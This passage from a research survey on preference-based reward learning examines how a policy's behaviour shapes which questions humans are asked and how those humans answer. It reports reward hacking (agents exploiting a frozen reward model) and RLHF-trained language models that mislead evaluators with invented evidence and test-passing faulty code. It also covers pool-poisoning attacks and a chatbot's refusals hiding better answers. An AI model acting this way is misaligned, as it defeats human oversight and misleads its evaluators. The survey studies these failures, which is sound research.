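They then plotted the next few selected pairs on a map of where the current policy was going. The clips from uniform and disagreement selection typically lay outside that area. Uniform selection picked such clips because most of the stored clips come from earlier policies. Disagreement selection probably picked them because the agent's early wandering left clips in parts of the plane where the reward models had learned almost nothing, so their predictions differed there. Policy-aligned selection kept the questions on the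 agent's current routes, and the agent learned to reach the goal much faster.

The learned reward wasn't an accurate copy of the true one. Hu and colleagues found that it penalized detours more strictly, which made it a better guide for the agent at that stage. They see this as an advantage, but it also means that good performance is weak evidence of an accurate reward model.

#### Results on larger tasks

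For larger tasks, Hu and colleagues built a method called query-policy alignment (QPA). It shrinks the buffer for questions from the last 100 episodes to the last 10 on most tasks, and to the last 30 or 60 on the door and drawer tasks. QPA has a single reward model and picks pairs at random from this buffer, without using disagreement.

QPA also takes half of the experience for training the policy's value estimates from the recent episodes, and it cuts each answered pair into many shorter pairs to get more training data for the reward model. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both choose questions by disagreement. SURF, a method from 2022, also adds guessed answers for pairs that nobody has judged. The last column shows an agent that trains directly on the true reward.

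| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

Averaged over five runs, QPA outperformed the other two methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues list. On two-legged walking, its average score was 672 with only 60 answers, while PEBBLE's was 571 with 150. The evidence is much weaker for the door and drawer tasks. QPA unlocked the door 80% of the time and PEBBLE 74%, but the standard deviation across runs was about 38 percentage points for both.

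These gains come from all of QPA's changes together. To isolate the effect of question choice, Hu and colleagues added only policy-aligned selection to PEBBLE on three of the walking and running tasks. The selected clips became much more probable under the current policy, and performance again improved considerably. They also compared QPA with PEBBLE on cheetah running using 100 human answers, given by two of the researchers, and QPA again did better.

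In another test, Hu and colleagues kept QPA but drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire store of past behavior. Performance declined, even though the older clips could include good behavior that the policy had abandoned. The researchers explain that random questions about old behavior find high-reward clips only by chance, so each one uses up an answer that could have improved the policy's current behavior.

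Later experiments also suggest that the choice among available clips matters less than engineers had hoped. *LEMUR* (2026), a system that learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, gained only modestly from selecting the most uncertain pairs in a pool ten times larger than needed. The length of behavior covered by each question mattered much more. If random selection does nearly as well as a selection rule, engineers have less reason to use the rule, and random selection gives the policy more direct influence over the questions. With random selection, if a robot spends 90% of its time in the kitchen, about 81% of the questions will compare two kitchen clips. A disagreement rule would at least favor the rare garden clips, if the pool contains any.

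### The cost of keeping questions close to the policy

Hu and colleagues illustrate a wasted question with a cartoon robot, Bob, who is trying to pick up blocks. The person overseeing Bob tells him not to harm humans when he needs advice on gripping. The question is wasted as a way to teach gripping, but most people would want the robot's reward model to contain the answer before it acts near a person. A rule that limits questions to recent behavior would allow this one only after the robot had come close to hurting someone.

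The mathematics that Hu and colleagues offer in support of their method has the same limit. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error in the system's estimates of long-run reward, if the learned reward were correct. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The total error in the estimated value of the policy is then at most

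$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in their experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated value, so accuracy in the states the policy visits matters a lot. But the bound contains no term for errors in other states. If the robot only mops and the learned reward for mopping is correct, $\epsilon$ is zero, even if the learned reward for throwing out food is badly wrong. Changing the policy also changes its visitation distribution, so a small $\epsilon$ for the old policy doesn't guarantee a small one for the new policy.

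The smaller buffer also lets the policy's behavior change the pool much faster. On the two-legged walking task, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the system asks ten questions every 20,000 steps, so 20 episodes pass between rounds of questions. A buffer of 100 episodes covers the last five of these intervals, while a buffer of 10 covers only the second half of the latest one. If the policy stops producing a behavior early in an interval, that behavior leaves the pool before the system can ask about it.

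There is still a good safety argument for asking about behavior close to the current policy's. When the learned reward overrates a behavior, the policy learns to do it more often, so clips of it fill the pool and people get a chance to correct the mistake. This matters because a policy in training tends to find and exploit such mistakes. If most questions concern old behavior, the correction comes late.

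Errors in the other direction don't correct themselves like this. When the learned reward underrates a behavior, the policy stops doing it, and the answers that would correct the mistake never arrive. The policy then needs some other reason to try the behavior again. In QPA the main reason is the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. Hu and colleagues removed this bonus and found that it was important to performance. They favor exploring with the policy and consider exploring with the questions wasteful. But when the questions are drawn from a pool of recent clips, they can cover only what the policy has recently done.

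Several later methods try to get wider coverage without wasting answers. *PB$^2$* (2025) criticizes QPA for choosing random questions from a "purely exploitative agent". It instead trains a population of agents. One agent only maximizes the learned reward, and the others also get a bonus for behaving differently from each other. In a navigation task, the population covered more of the possible behavior. Giving each agent its own reward model from an ensemble wasn't enough to keep the agents diverse, because the ensemble represented uncertainty about the reward poorly. Poor uncertainty estimates also affect disagreement rules in general, since a question gets a low score if the models share a mistake.

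*UBP2* (2026) goes back to ranking pairs from the whole store of past behavior to avoid missing an informative comparison. Its score combines uncertainty with the predicted preference, which favors clips that look valuable, so it doesn't rely on chance to find good old clips, unlike the random questions in Hu and colleagues' test. A larger store makes it harder for a policy to remove a behavior from the pool by no longer producing it, but the store still lacks any behavior that no version of the policy ever produced.

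*OPRIDE* (2026) also addresses the concern that disagreement and information gain lead to questions about parts of the environment that don't matter, but it measures relevance by the best policy rather than the current one. It chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about what the best policy is. In the food example, the current policy only mops, so QPA would ask about mopping. A learner trying to identify the best policy would ask about the food, because throwing it out might be worth twice as much as mopping. *OPRIDE* can ask such questions because it works with a fixed set of recorded behavior, which the policy can't shrink.

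The benchmarks measure how well the final policy performs in the environment where it trained. A reward model's error about a harmful behavior doesn't lower the score as long as the policy never tries that behavior there. The results alone are therefore not enough to decide how much coverage a system should give up for efficiency.

### Rewarding the policy for reaching uncertain states

Hu and colleagues bring the questions to where the policy already goes. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse and send the policy to where the questions are. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the learned reward:

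$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat r_i(s,a) + \beta_t\, \text{std}_i\, \hat r_i(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r_i(s,a)$ is the reward that model $i$ in an ensemble of three predicts for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The standard deviation measures how much the models disagree, and the weight $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry formula) sets how much that disagreement adds to the policy's reward.

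A weight of 1 changes the robot's choice in the food example. Throwing out the food earns 0 + 1.63, washing the vase earns 0.67 + 0.94, and mopping earns 1 + 0. The robot therefore throws out the food, and the clip of it doing so returns to the pool. RUNE also uses disagreement to select questions, so the clip is likely to lead to a question about the food. As people's answers bring the models into agreement, the bonus shrinks and the robot goes back to choosing the action with the highest predicted reward.

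The actual bonus was much smaller. Liang and colleagues kept all predicted rewards between -1 and 1 and started with a weight of 0.05, so the bonus could add at most about 0.06 per step. The weight decayed during training, halving after roughly 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps, depending on the setting. A bonus this small will mostly affect the choice between behaviors with similar predicted rewards.

Even so, the bonus helped in simulated robot-arm tasks. With 500 answers, the success rate rose from 86% to 99% for closing a window and from 80% to 100% for closing a door. With 5,000 answers, the success rate for unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80%, but both figures varied by about 40 percentage points between runs. The bonus also helped a system that learns only from the current policy's behavior, raising its success rate at pressing a button from 35% to 51% with 10,000 answers.

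Liang and colleagues tested the learned reward on states that a random policy had reached, as well as on states that the trained policy preferred. In a door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's. This is evidence that sending the policy to uncertain states improves the reward model across a wider range of states. QPA's benchmark scores can't provide such evidence.

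The bonus and the selection rule both use the ensemble's disagreement, but the bonus depends on the spread in the predicted reward of a single state and action, while a question's score depends on the spread in the predicted winner of a pair. Suppose the three models give one clip 0.6, 0.1 and -0.4, and another clip 0.5, 0 and -0.5. The predictions for each clip vary widely, so both clips would earn a large bonus. But every model puts the first clip ahead by 0.1, so a question about this pair would score zero. The bonus leads to a useful question only if the pool also contains a clip that some models rank above the new one and others rank below it.

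*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) builds a similar bonus into its reward, so that disagreement always increases a state's reward. In both systems, ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to make a policy fill the pool with clips that the selection rule scores highly. The results show that a small change in reward can shift the policy's behavior enough to change what people are asked. The engineers deliberately rewarded this behavior, so the results aren't evidence that a policy would steer its questions without such a reward.

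Subtracting a measure of uncertainty from the learned reward, instead of adding it, would make the questions worse. Engineers sometimes do this to keep the policy from exploiting errors in parts of the environment where the reward model is unreliable. With a weight of 1, throwing out the food would then earn -1.63 instead of 1.63, so the robot would have even less reason to do it. This precaution is sensible while the robot is acting on its current beliefs, but if the same behavior supplies the candidate pool, it also keeps out the clips the learner most needs to ask about.

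### Language models write their own candidates

For a chatbot, the prompt serves partly as the state, and written responses take the place of clips. The model usually doesn't control which prompts it gets. But if developers sample the responses from the model they are training, the model still determines which responses people can compare.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a system of this kind. The prompts come from a fixed public data set of conversations, and the current policy writes several candidate responses to each one. The reward model gives every response an expected score and an uncertainty. To reduce computation, the system estimates the uncertainty using only the weights in the reward model's last layer, about 500 of them. It measures how much worse the model would fit the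 answers if those weights changed. If a weight could change a lot without making the fit much worse, the answers so far leave its value uncertain.

To choose a pair, the system samples a reward function from the posterior and takes the response that scores highest under it. It can then choose the second response in two ways. One favors responses with a high predicted chance of winning, so the pair consists of two strong responses. The other picks the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. A parameter $\alpha$ mixes the two methods, with $\alpha = 1$ using only the first method and $\alpha = 0$ using only the second.

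With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences correctly 59.7% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 56.1% of the time when the system picked two of the language model's responses at random, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting was $\alpha = 1$, with 63.5% against 54.9% for random pairs, but this was a single run. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration helps less once the reward model is accurate enough. This explanation is doubtful, because at 63.5% accuracy the reward model still gets more than a third of the comparisons wrong. The experiment also used a language model with only 70 million parameters and another reward model in place of human judges, and it didn't test whether the better reward model led to a better chatbot.

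The policy affects which questions can be asked whatever the size of the model, though. Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain kind of medical question 99% of the time, and the system samples eight responses per prompt. The chance that at least one of the eight is a real answer is 7.7%. On more than nine out of ten of these prompts, people can only compare refusals and can't say that they would have preferred an answer. If further training raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, the chance falls to 0.8%. These prompts still come up as often as before, so a developer who checks only whether the questions cover the right topics would miss the change.

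Developers can widen the pool by sampling more responses or making the sampling more random. They can also take responses from elsewhere, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does with 30 other language models. If they use only the model's own responses, a better selection rule may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests active selection in an online version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model for its training signal. The rule first selects cases where the language model is uncertain, then filters them by the gap in predicted reward. Random selection from the model's own responses was a strong competitor.

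### Evidence from poisoned pools

Security research gives more direct evidence that controlling the pool can be enough to exploit a fixed rule. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who altered only 0.5% to 1.0% of an image classifier's pool could later cause a chosen error in up to 94% of attempts, even though all the labels were correct. However, this outside attacker differed from a trained policy in that it could inspect the model's parameters and plan against them. Without that access, the advantage over random selection disappeared.

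In *Adversarial Learning*, an earlier study of a simple classifier, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) found that a rule that always chose the most uncertain item selected an adversary's additions every time. Switching to a different rule some of the time reduced the damage and did little harm when there was no attack. This defense works because the original items remain in the pool, so the other rule can still select them. It would help much less against a policy that never produces the relevant clips.

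## Behavior that changes the answers and the beliefs built on them

Two learners with the same acquisition function and candidate pool can still ask different questions, because the function scores each question using the learner's posterior. The agent's behavior affects the posterior through people's answers and, in some systems, through labels that a program assigns to the agent's clips without asking anyone.

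### Early answers shape later questions

Suppose the household robot can drive at eight speeds, and the learner initially assigns each an equal probability of being the owner's favorite. The favorite is speed 7, and the owner always prefers the clip whose speed is closer to 7. In the first round, the pool contains only clips of the early policy. By the second round, the robot has tried every speed, so the pool is the same whatever the early policy did.

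| Speeds the early policy used | First question | Speeds still possible | Second question | Speeds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4 or 5? | 5 to 8 | 6 or 7? | 7 and 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 or 3? | 3 to 8 | 5 or 6? | 6, 7 and 8 |

Comparing 4 with 5 yields 1 bit. The best comparison available from the slow robot's pool, 2 with 3, yields 0.81 bits. The second questions differ only because the learners' beliefs differ. The slow robot's learner hasn't concluded anything false, and more questions would close the gap. With a correct answer model, early habits therefore waste some of the owner's answers but don't bias the reward.

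If the learner's model of how people answer is wrong, an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose the slow robot's owner picks 2 over 3 by accident, and the model assumes that people never err. The learner then rules out speeds 3 to 8. Comparing any two of those speeds scores zero, and so does repeating the original question, so the rule never chooses a question that revisits the mistake. If the model correctly assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, the learner still gives those speeds a 25% chance. Repeating the question would then score 0.41 bits, so the rule could choose it again.

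Real systems keep their early answers for a long time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games and stored every answered pair of clips in one buffer. The reward model trained on random batches from this buffer, so an old answer counted as much as a new one. Of the 6,800 answers in a full run, 500 concerned the first policy, which had only imitated human players. Under their schedule, those 500 still made up about a fifth of the buffer after a tenth of the training. Their system chose clips at random, so the old answers influenced the reward but not the choice of questions.

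Later answers can correct some early errors. Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the agents found behavior that raised the predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. They saw no lasting exploitation of this kind when the reward model kept learning alongside the agent. This fits the earlier point that people can correct an overrated behavior once it fills the pool, although here a program that knew the game score gave most of the answers.

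### People judge an agent by what it usually does

An answer can also depend on the agent's past behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. After every step, the participant moved a slider between -50 (severe punishment) and 50 (high praise).

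The dog's behavior was preprogrammed. In the first two rounds it behaved as the participant had been led to expect. In the third it always took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but is longer than necessary. Participants who had been watching a bad dog mildly praised the first step of that round, giving it an average score of 9.8, while those who had been watching an alright dog or a good dog clearly disapproved of the same step, with average scores of -18.3 and -10.8.

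MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, while $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The model explains why people praised a bad dog for improving. It fits the alright dog less well, because that dog behaved as usual and so had an advantage of zero, yet it got the lowest average score. The difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that people are kinder to an agent they think is bad.

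Comparisons partly protect against this effect. $V^{\pi}(s)$ cancels when the learner takes the difference between two clips that start in the same state, but not when they start in different states. Suppose a kitchen clip is worth 7 and a garden clip is worth 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, a person who judges the clips by these values picks the kitchen 98% of the time. Now suppose the person judges by advantage, and the robot usually earns 8 in the kitchen and 1 in the garden. The advantages are -1 and 2, so the person picks the kitchen only 5% of the time. If the robot improves until it usually earns 4 in the garden, the person picks each of the same two clips 50% of the time.

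A learner with a correct answer model could undo this by estimating what the person expects of the robot and adding it back. But the person's expectations depend on which behavior they saw, and reward learners seldom record this. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the problem with COACH, an algorithm that uses the feedback as an advantage and adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can still perform suboptimally with advantage feedback, and they proved that a modified version converges.

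People may also answer strategically to steer the agent. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The reward model learned to give high reward to the first steps of the exploration in themselves, which trapped the agent in repetitive behavior.

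### Convincing mistakes

A person who knows nothing about the agent's past can still make more mistakes in judging its outputs as its policy changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained the first with two different reward models and the second with a simple imitation of how people check code. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators didn't know which version had produced each output.

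| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. Evaluators of the code spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't simply become careless.

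Such a shift makes an old answer model overconfident. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones. If people also approve 41.0% of the wrong answers, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong ones, the chance is only 55%. A learner that still uses the old 41.0% rate after the shift will therefore overestimate this chance by 11 percentage points.

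Updating the error rate would fix this, but someone has to measure it again for each new policy. Wen and colleagues could measure it because they had unit tests for the programs and answer keys written by people without time limits. Developers mostly rely on human feedback for tasks that have neither. Wen and colleagues also didn't train another reward model on the evaluators' answers, so their experiment doesn't show how far the errors would grow over repeated rounds.

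### When the preference itself changes

In the examples so far, the person's wishes stay fixed and only the answers vary, but contact with an AI system can also change what people choose. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. In the final sample of 944 people, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot chose one for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both in people who had first wanted the chatbot and in people who had wanted a human.

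These participants chose right after the conversation, so the effect might have been brief. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

These results don't come from reward learning. Also, a changed choice doesn't always mean changed wishes. Participants found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may simply have learned what it could do. Their later answers would then be better evidence of what they had wanted all along. But if the conversation changed what they wanted, early and late answers describe different wishes, and even a perfect answer model can't combine them into one correct reward. Developers would have to decide whether the person's wishes from before or after the agent's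 influence should count. Armstrong and colleagues would call this learning process influenceable, and also riggable if the agent can predict the direction of the change.

General preferences about AI may be more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people saw the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words first may have encouraged them to agree, and a person can keep the same general principles while judging particular answers differently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants' choices implied very different weights on the same features from one session to the next. A learner that has only the choices can't easily distinguish a change of mind from inconsistent answering.

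### Why reward learners rarely have a correct answer model

The usual model of people's answers is wrong even before the agent influences anyone. It assumes that people compare the total reward inside two clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments by Knox and colleagues in which regret, meaning how far behavior falls short of the best possible, predicted people's choices better. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge an unfinished clip by what they imagine happening next. Suppose one clip shows the robot driving toward a spill, another shows it driving away, and neither shows any cleaning. The usual model predicts that owners are equally likely to pick either clip, but most would pick the first.

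A better formula would still need information that developers rarely collect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the rater's current state $s$, such as stress or fatigue, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y \mid s)\, -\, r(x,y' \mid s)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects tend to average out over many answers. If most raters are in a similar unusual state, averaging doesn't remove the shift, and it enters the learned reward. To correct for it, a learner would need to know the rater's state $s$, but preference data sets usually don't record what raters saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this effect as a hypothesis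 and haven't measured its size. If the hypothesis is right, a policy could affect raters' states, because its outputs are part of what they read all day.

Some answers may not express a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct an opinion on the spot from cues in the situation. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would mostly cancel in a large group, so a change of this size suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction.

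Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people and changing the interface systematically shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. Such changes may make the standard formula more accurate, but they also show how much an answer can depend on things other than the reward.

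### Labels that nobody gave

A reward model can also train on behavior that no person has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added this to PEBBLE, the robotics system described earlier. The program draws random pairs of clips from the policy's stored behavior, and the reward model predicts which clip in each pair would be preferred. If its confidence exceeds a threshold of 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the reward model trains on it together with the answers collected so far. In the experiments, a script with access to the true reward answered the questions in place of a person. In runs with a budget of fewer than 1,000 answers, the program sampled 100 unjudged pairs for every judged one.

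These guesses can remove a question. Suppose a simple Bayesian learner assigns equal probability to 1, 2 and 3 as the weight $w$ that the owner puts on each unit of quiet. Many stored pairs differ only in that one clip is four units quieter. The quieter clip has a 98.2% chance of winning if $w = 1$, and almost 100% if $w$ is 2 or 3. The average is 99.4%, so the program labels the quieter clip the winner.

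One such label barely changes the learner's belief, but if the learner treats 100 of them as human answers, its belief that $w = 1$ falls from 33% to 7.6%, even though the owner hasn't answered anything.

Suppose the pool includes a pair where one clip is 20 units quieter but loses 30 points for being slow. The reward gap is $20w - 30$, so the owner would almost certainly reject the quiet clip if $w = 1$ and choose it otherwise. Asking about this pair yields 0.92 bits before the pseudo-labels and 0.39 bits after them. If another question yields 0.5 bits, the system now asks that one instead.

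The learner has become too certain because it predicts that 0.6% of the quieter clips will lose, while none lose in the pseudo-labels. If $w$ really is 1, the quieter clip would lose in about two of a hundred human answers. Each such answer would be more than 50 times as likely under $w = 1$ as under $w = 2$, so these answers would usually raise the learner's belief in $w = 1$ again.

Under a correct answer model, pseudo-labels would not change the learner's beliefs. The program computes each label from those existing beliefs, so the label would be the same whatever the owner wanted, and it cancels in Bayes' rule, as the acquisition function's choice of question does. Engineers still count the labels as evidence because doing so can help a neural network generalize from few answers. Park and colleagues report that on a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 answers to match an agent given the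 true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

But the benefit isn't consistent. SURF beat PEBBLE on only one of the five tasks in Hu and colleagues' comparison shown earlier. Ibarz and colleagues tried a different method for learning from unjudged clips and found that it helped little and made training less stable.

Park and colleagues didn't measure how pseudo-labels change the questions SURF selects. SURF selects questions by disagreement among three reward models. If all three train on the same pseudo-labels, they should become more alike, and the disagreement scores of related questions should fall. If each trains on its own pseudo-labels, two models that confidently predict opposite answers will keep disagreeing. In both cases, the policy affects which pseudo-labels enter training, because the clips come from its own behavior.

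Methods for language models use pseudo-labels too. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues) repeatedly labels new examples and keeps the most confident labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward threshold to sort individual responses into winners and losers. In these methods, the policy being trained can influence the labels only if developers take the unlabeled responses from that policy.

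#### Automatic losses against a demonstration

In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues used a fixed rule to generate extra labels. They paired each clip from the 500 initial pairs with a random clip of a human player and recorded the human's clip as the winner. This added 1,000 labels, so two-thirds of the first training data was labeled without anyone judging the clips.

The labels helped in three games where a beginner rarely finds any reward, but they hurt in Breakout, where the human players hadn't used the best strategy, tunneling behind the bricks. The rule applied only to clips from the first policy, so later behavior wasn't automatically ranked below a demonstration.

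A correct answer model would include the chance that the agent's clip is better. Estimating that chance would require people to compare some of these pairs, which the automatic labels are meant to avoid. The labels didn't affect which questions were asked in this experiment, because the system chose clips at random. In a system that chooses clips on which the reward models disagree, the labels could make the models agree that the agent's early behavior is bad before anyone has looked at it.

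### Questions about imagined behavior

Some systems, such as ReQueST, show people hypothetical behavior generated with a dynamics model, which learns from recorded experience to predict what happens after each action. If that experience comes from the agent, the agent's habits affect which hypothetical behaviors look realistic. For example, a robot that has never carried a full bucket provides no data on how water spills. The model may then produce an implausible clip that a realism check rejects, or a convincing clip in which the water stays in the bucket. A correct answer model can't restore the rejected question. It also can't fix the error in the convincing clip by itself, because the owner correctly approves of what the clip shows, and the learner then credits that approval to an action that would flood the floor.

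## Shared representations and joint training of the query model and the policy

A question's score can change even if nobody has answered anything and the candidate pool hasn't changed. The learner computes its uncertainty from the encoder's features, so anything that trains the encoder can change that uncertainty. If policy training updates the encoder, it can therefore reorder the questions.

### How the encoder sets the uncertainty

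Suppose the household robot's learner describes each clip by two features, speed and noise, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the two. Its beliefs about the two weights are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the clips in a question differ by $d_1$ in speed and $d_2$ in noise, the variance of the predicted reward difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2) = d_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_1) + d_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_2) = d_1^2 + d_2^2$$

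The clips in question A differ by 1 in speed and are equally noisy, so the variance is 1. The clips in question B differ by 1.2 in noise and are equally fast, so the variance is 1.44. A rule that picks the question with the largest variance therefore selects question B. Expected information gain also ranks question B higher, at about 0.18 bits compared with about 0.14 for question A under the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$.

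Now suppose policy training shrinks the noise feature tenfold. The clips in question B then differ by only 0.12, their variance falls to 0.0144, and the expected information falls to 0.003 bits. The system asks question A instead, although the owner hasn't answered anything, all the clips are still in the pool, and the rule is the same.

Policy training could plausibly do this. The robot needs to track its speed to move, but the learned reward puts an average weight of 0 on noise, so the noise feature doesn't help the policy increase that reward. If the encoder drops the feature, the learner stops asking about noise, and the average weight on noise stays at 0.

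The system could take a long time to return to question B. In the usual Gaussian approximation, each answer to question A raises the speed weight's precision (one divided by its variance) by at most 0.25. The precision has to rise from 1 to about 69 before question A's variance drops below 0.0144, which takes at least 274 answers.

A learner with information about the shrinkage could correct for it. If the noise feature is ten times smaller, its weight must be ten times larger to have the same effect, so the variance of the weight should rise from 1 to 100. Question B's variance would then be 100 × 0.0144 = 1.44, as before. The error comes from keeping the old distribution over a weight after the feature it multiplies has changed.

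The same error can bias the learned reward. Suppose the owner dislikes noise, with a weight of -2 on the original feature. This weight is unusual but possible under the learner's prior, since it is two standard deviations from the average. On the shrunken feature, the same dislike corresponds to a weight of -20, which is twenty standard deviations away. A learner that keeps its old prior will underestimate the dislike even after the owner has answered several questions about noise.

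Ensembles have this problem too if their members share an encoder. Suppose three reward models put weights of -1, 0 and 1 on noise. For question B, they give the noisier clip a 23%, 50% and 77% chance of being preferred. After the shrinkage, the chances are 47%, 50% and 53%, so their standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.02. The models could recover their disagreement by learning larger weights, but training doesn't push them to do so without answers about noise.

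Such a change would be hard to spot by inspecting a language model. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors ranging from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, and a property such as politeness needn't correspond to any single number.

### Uncertainty outside the tracked directions

A learner can also miss a question because it tracks uncertainty in only some directions. Zhou and Biyik do this deliberately in their method, Preference EKF, to make expected information gain affordable for neural networks. In its main version, the method works as follows:

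1. The learner trains a reward network on a small starting set of answers and records the network's weights along the way.
2. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarize a table of numbers, finds the main directions in which the weights moved. The learner keeps 200 of them in a matrix $M$, which stays fixed from then on.
3. The learner writes the network's weights as $\theta = \theta_* + Mz$, where $\theta_*$ is the result of the initial training and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. Its beliefs about $z$ form a Gaussian distribution.
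4. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, updates these beliefs. The learner then samples reward networks from them to score the next questions.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the network's weights, meaning how much the difference changes if each weight changes a little. If $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the beliefs about $z$, the variance of the reward difference is approximately

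$$g^\top M\, \Sigma_z\, M^\top g$$

If $M^\top g = 0$, the variance is zero, however little anyone knows about the owner's answer.

For example, suppose the robot's learner tracks only one direction, in which the weights on speed and noise rise and fall together. A question whose clips differ by 1 in speed and by -1 in noise would have a variance of 2 under the full beliefs. Under the restricted beliefs the two effects always cancel, so the learner predicts a tie with certainty and gives the question the lowest possible score.

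Zhou and Biyik's reward networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 weights, so 200 directions cover less than 4% of the dimensions. Even so, on 12 sets of recorded behavior from simulated control tasks, with 60 answers each, Preference EKF predicted held-out answers at least as well as the alternatives and trained about five times faster than an ensemble. This is good evidence that the omitted directions mattered little for comparisons of recorded behavior, but much weaker evidence that they matter little for behavior the recordings don't contain.

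A policy could influence the directions if it supplied the clips for the initial training. If the robot only mopped during that period, the weights that matter for throwing out food might hardly change, and the learner would leave them out. This can't happen in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, which use a fixed pool of recorded clips and train policies only after reward learning has finished. Zhou and Biyik leave the interaction between reward learning and policy training to future work, and they warn that the restriction could lose information or neglect minority preferences.

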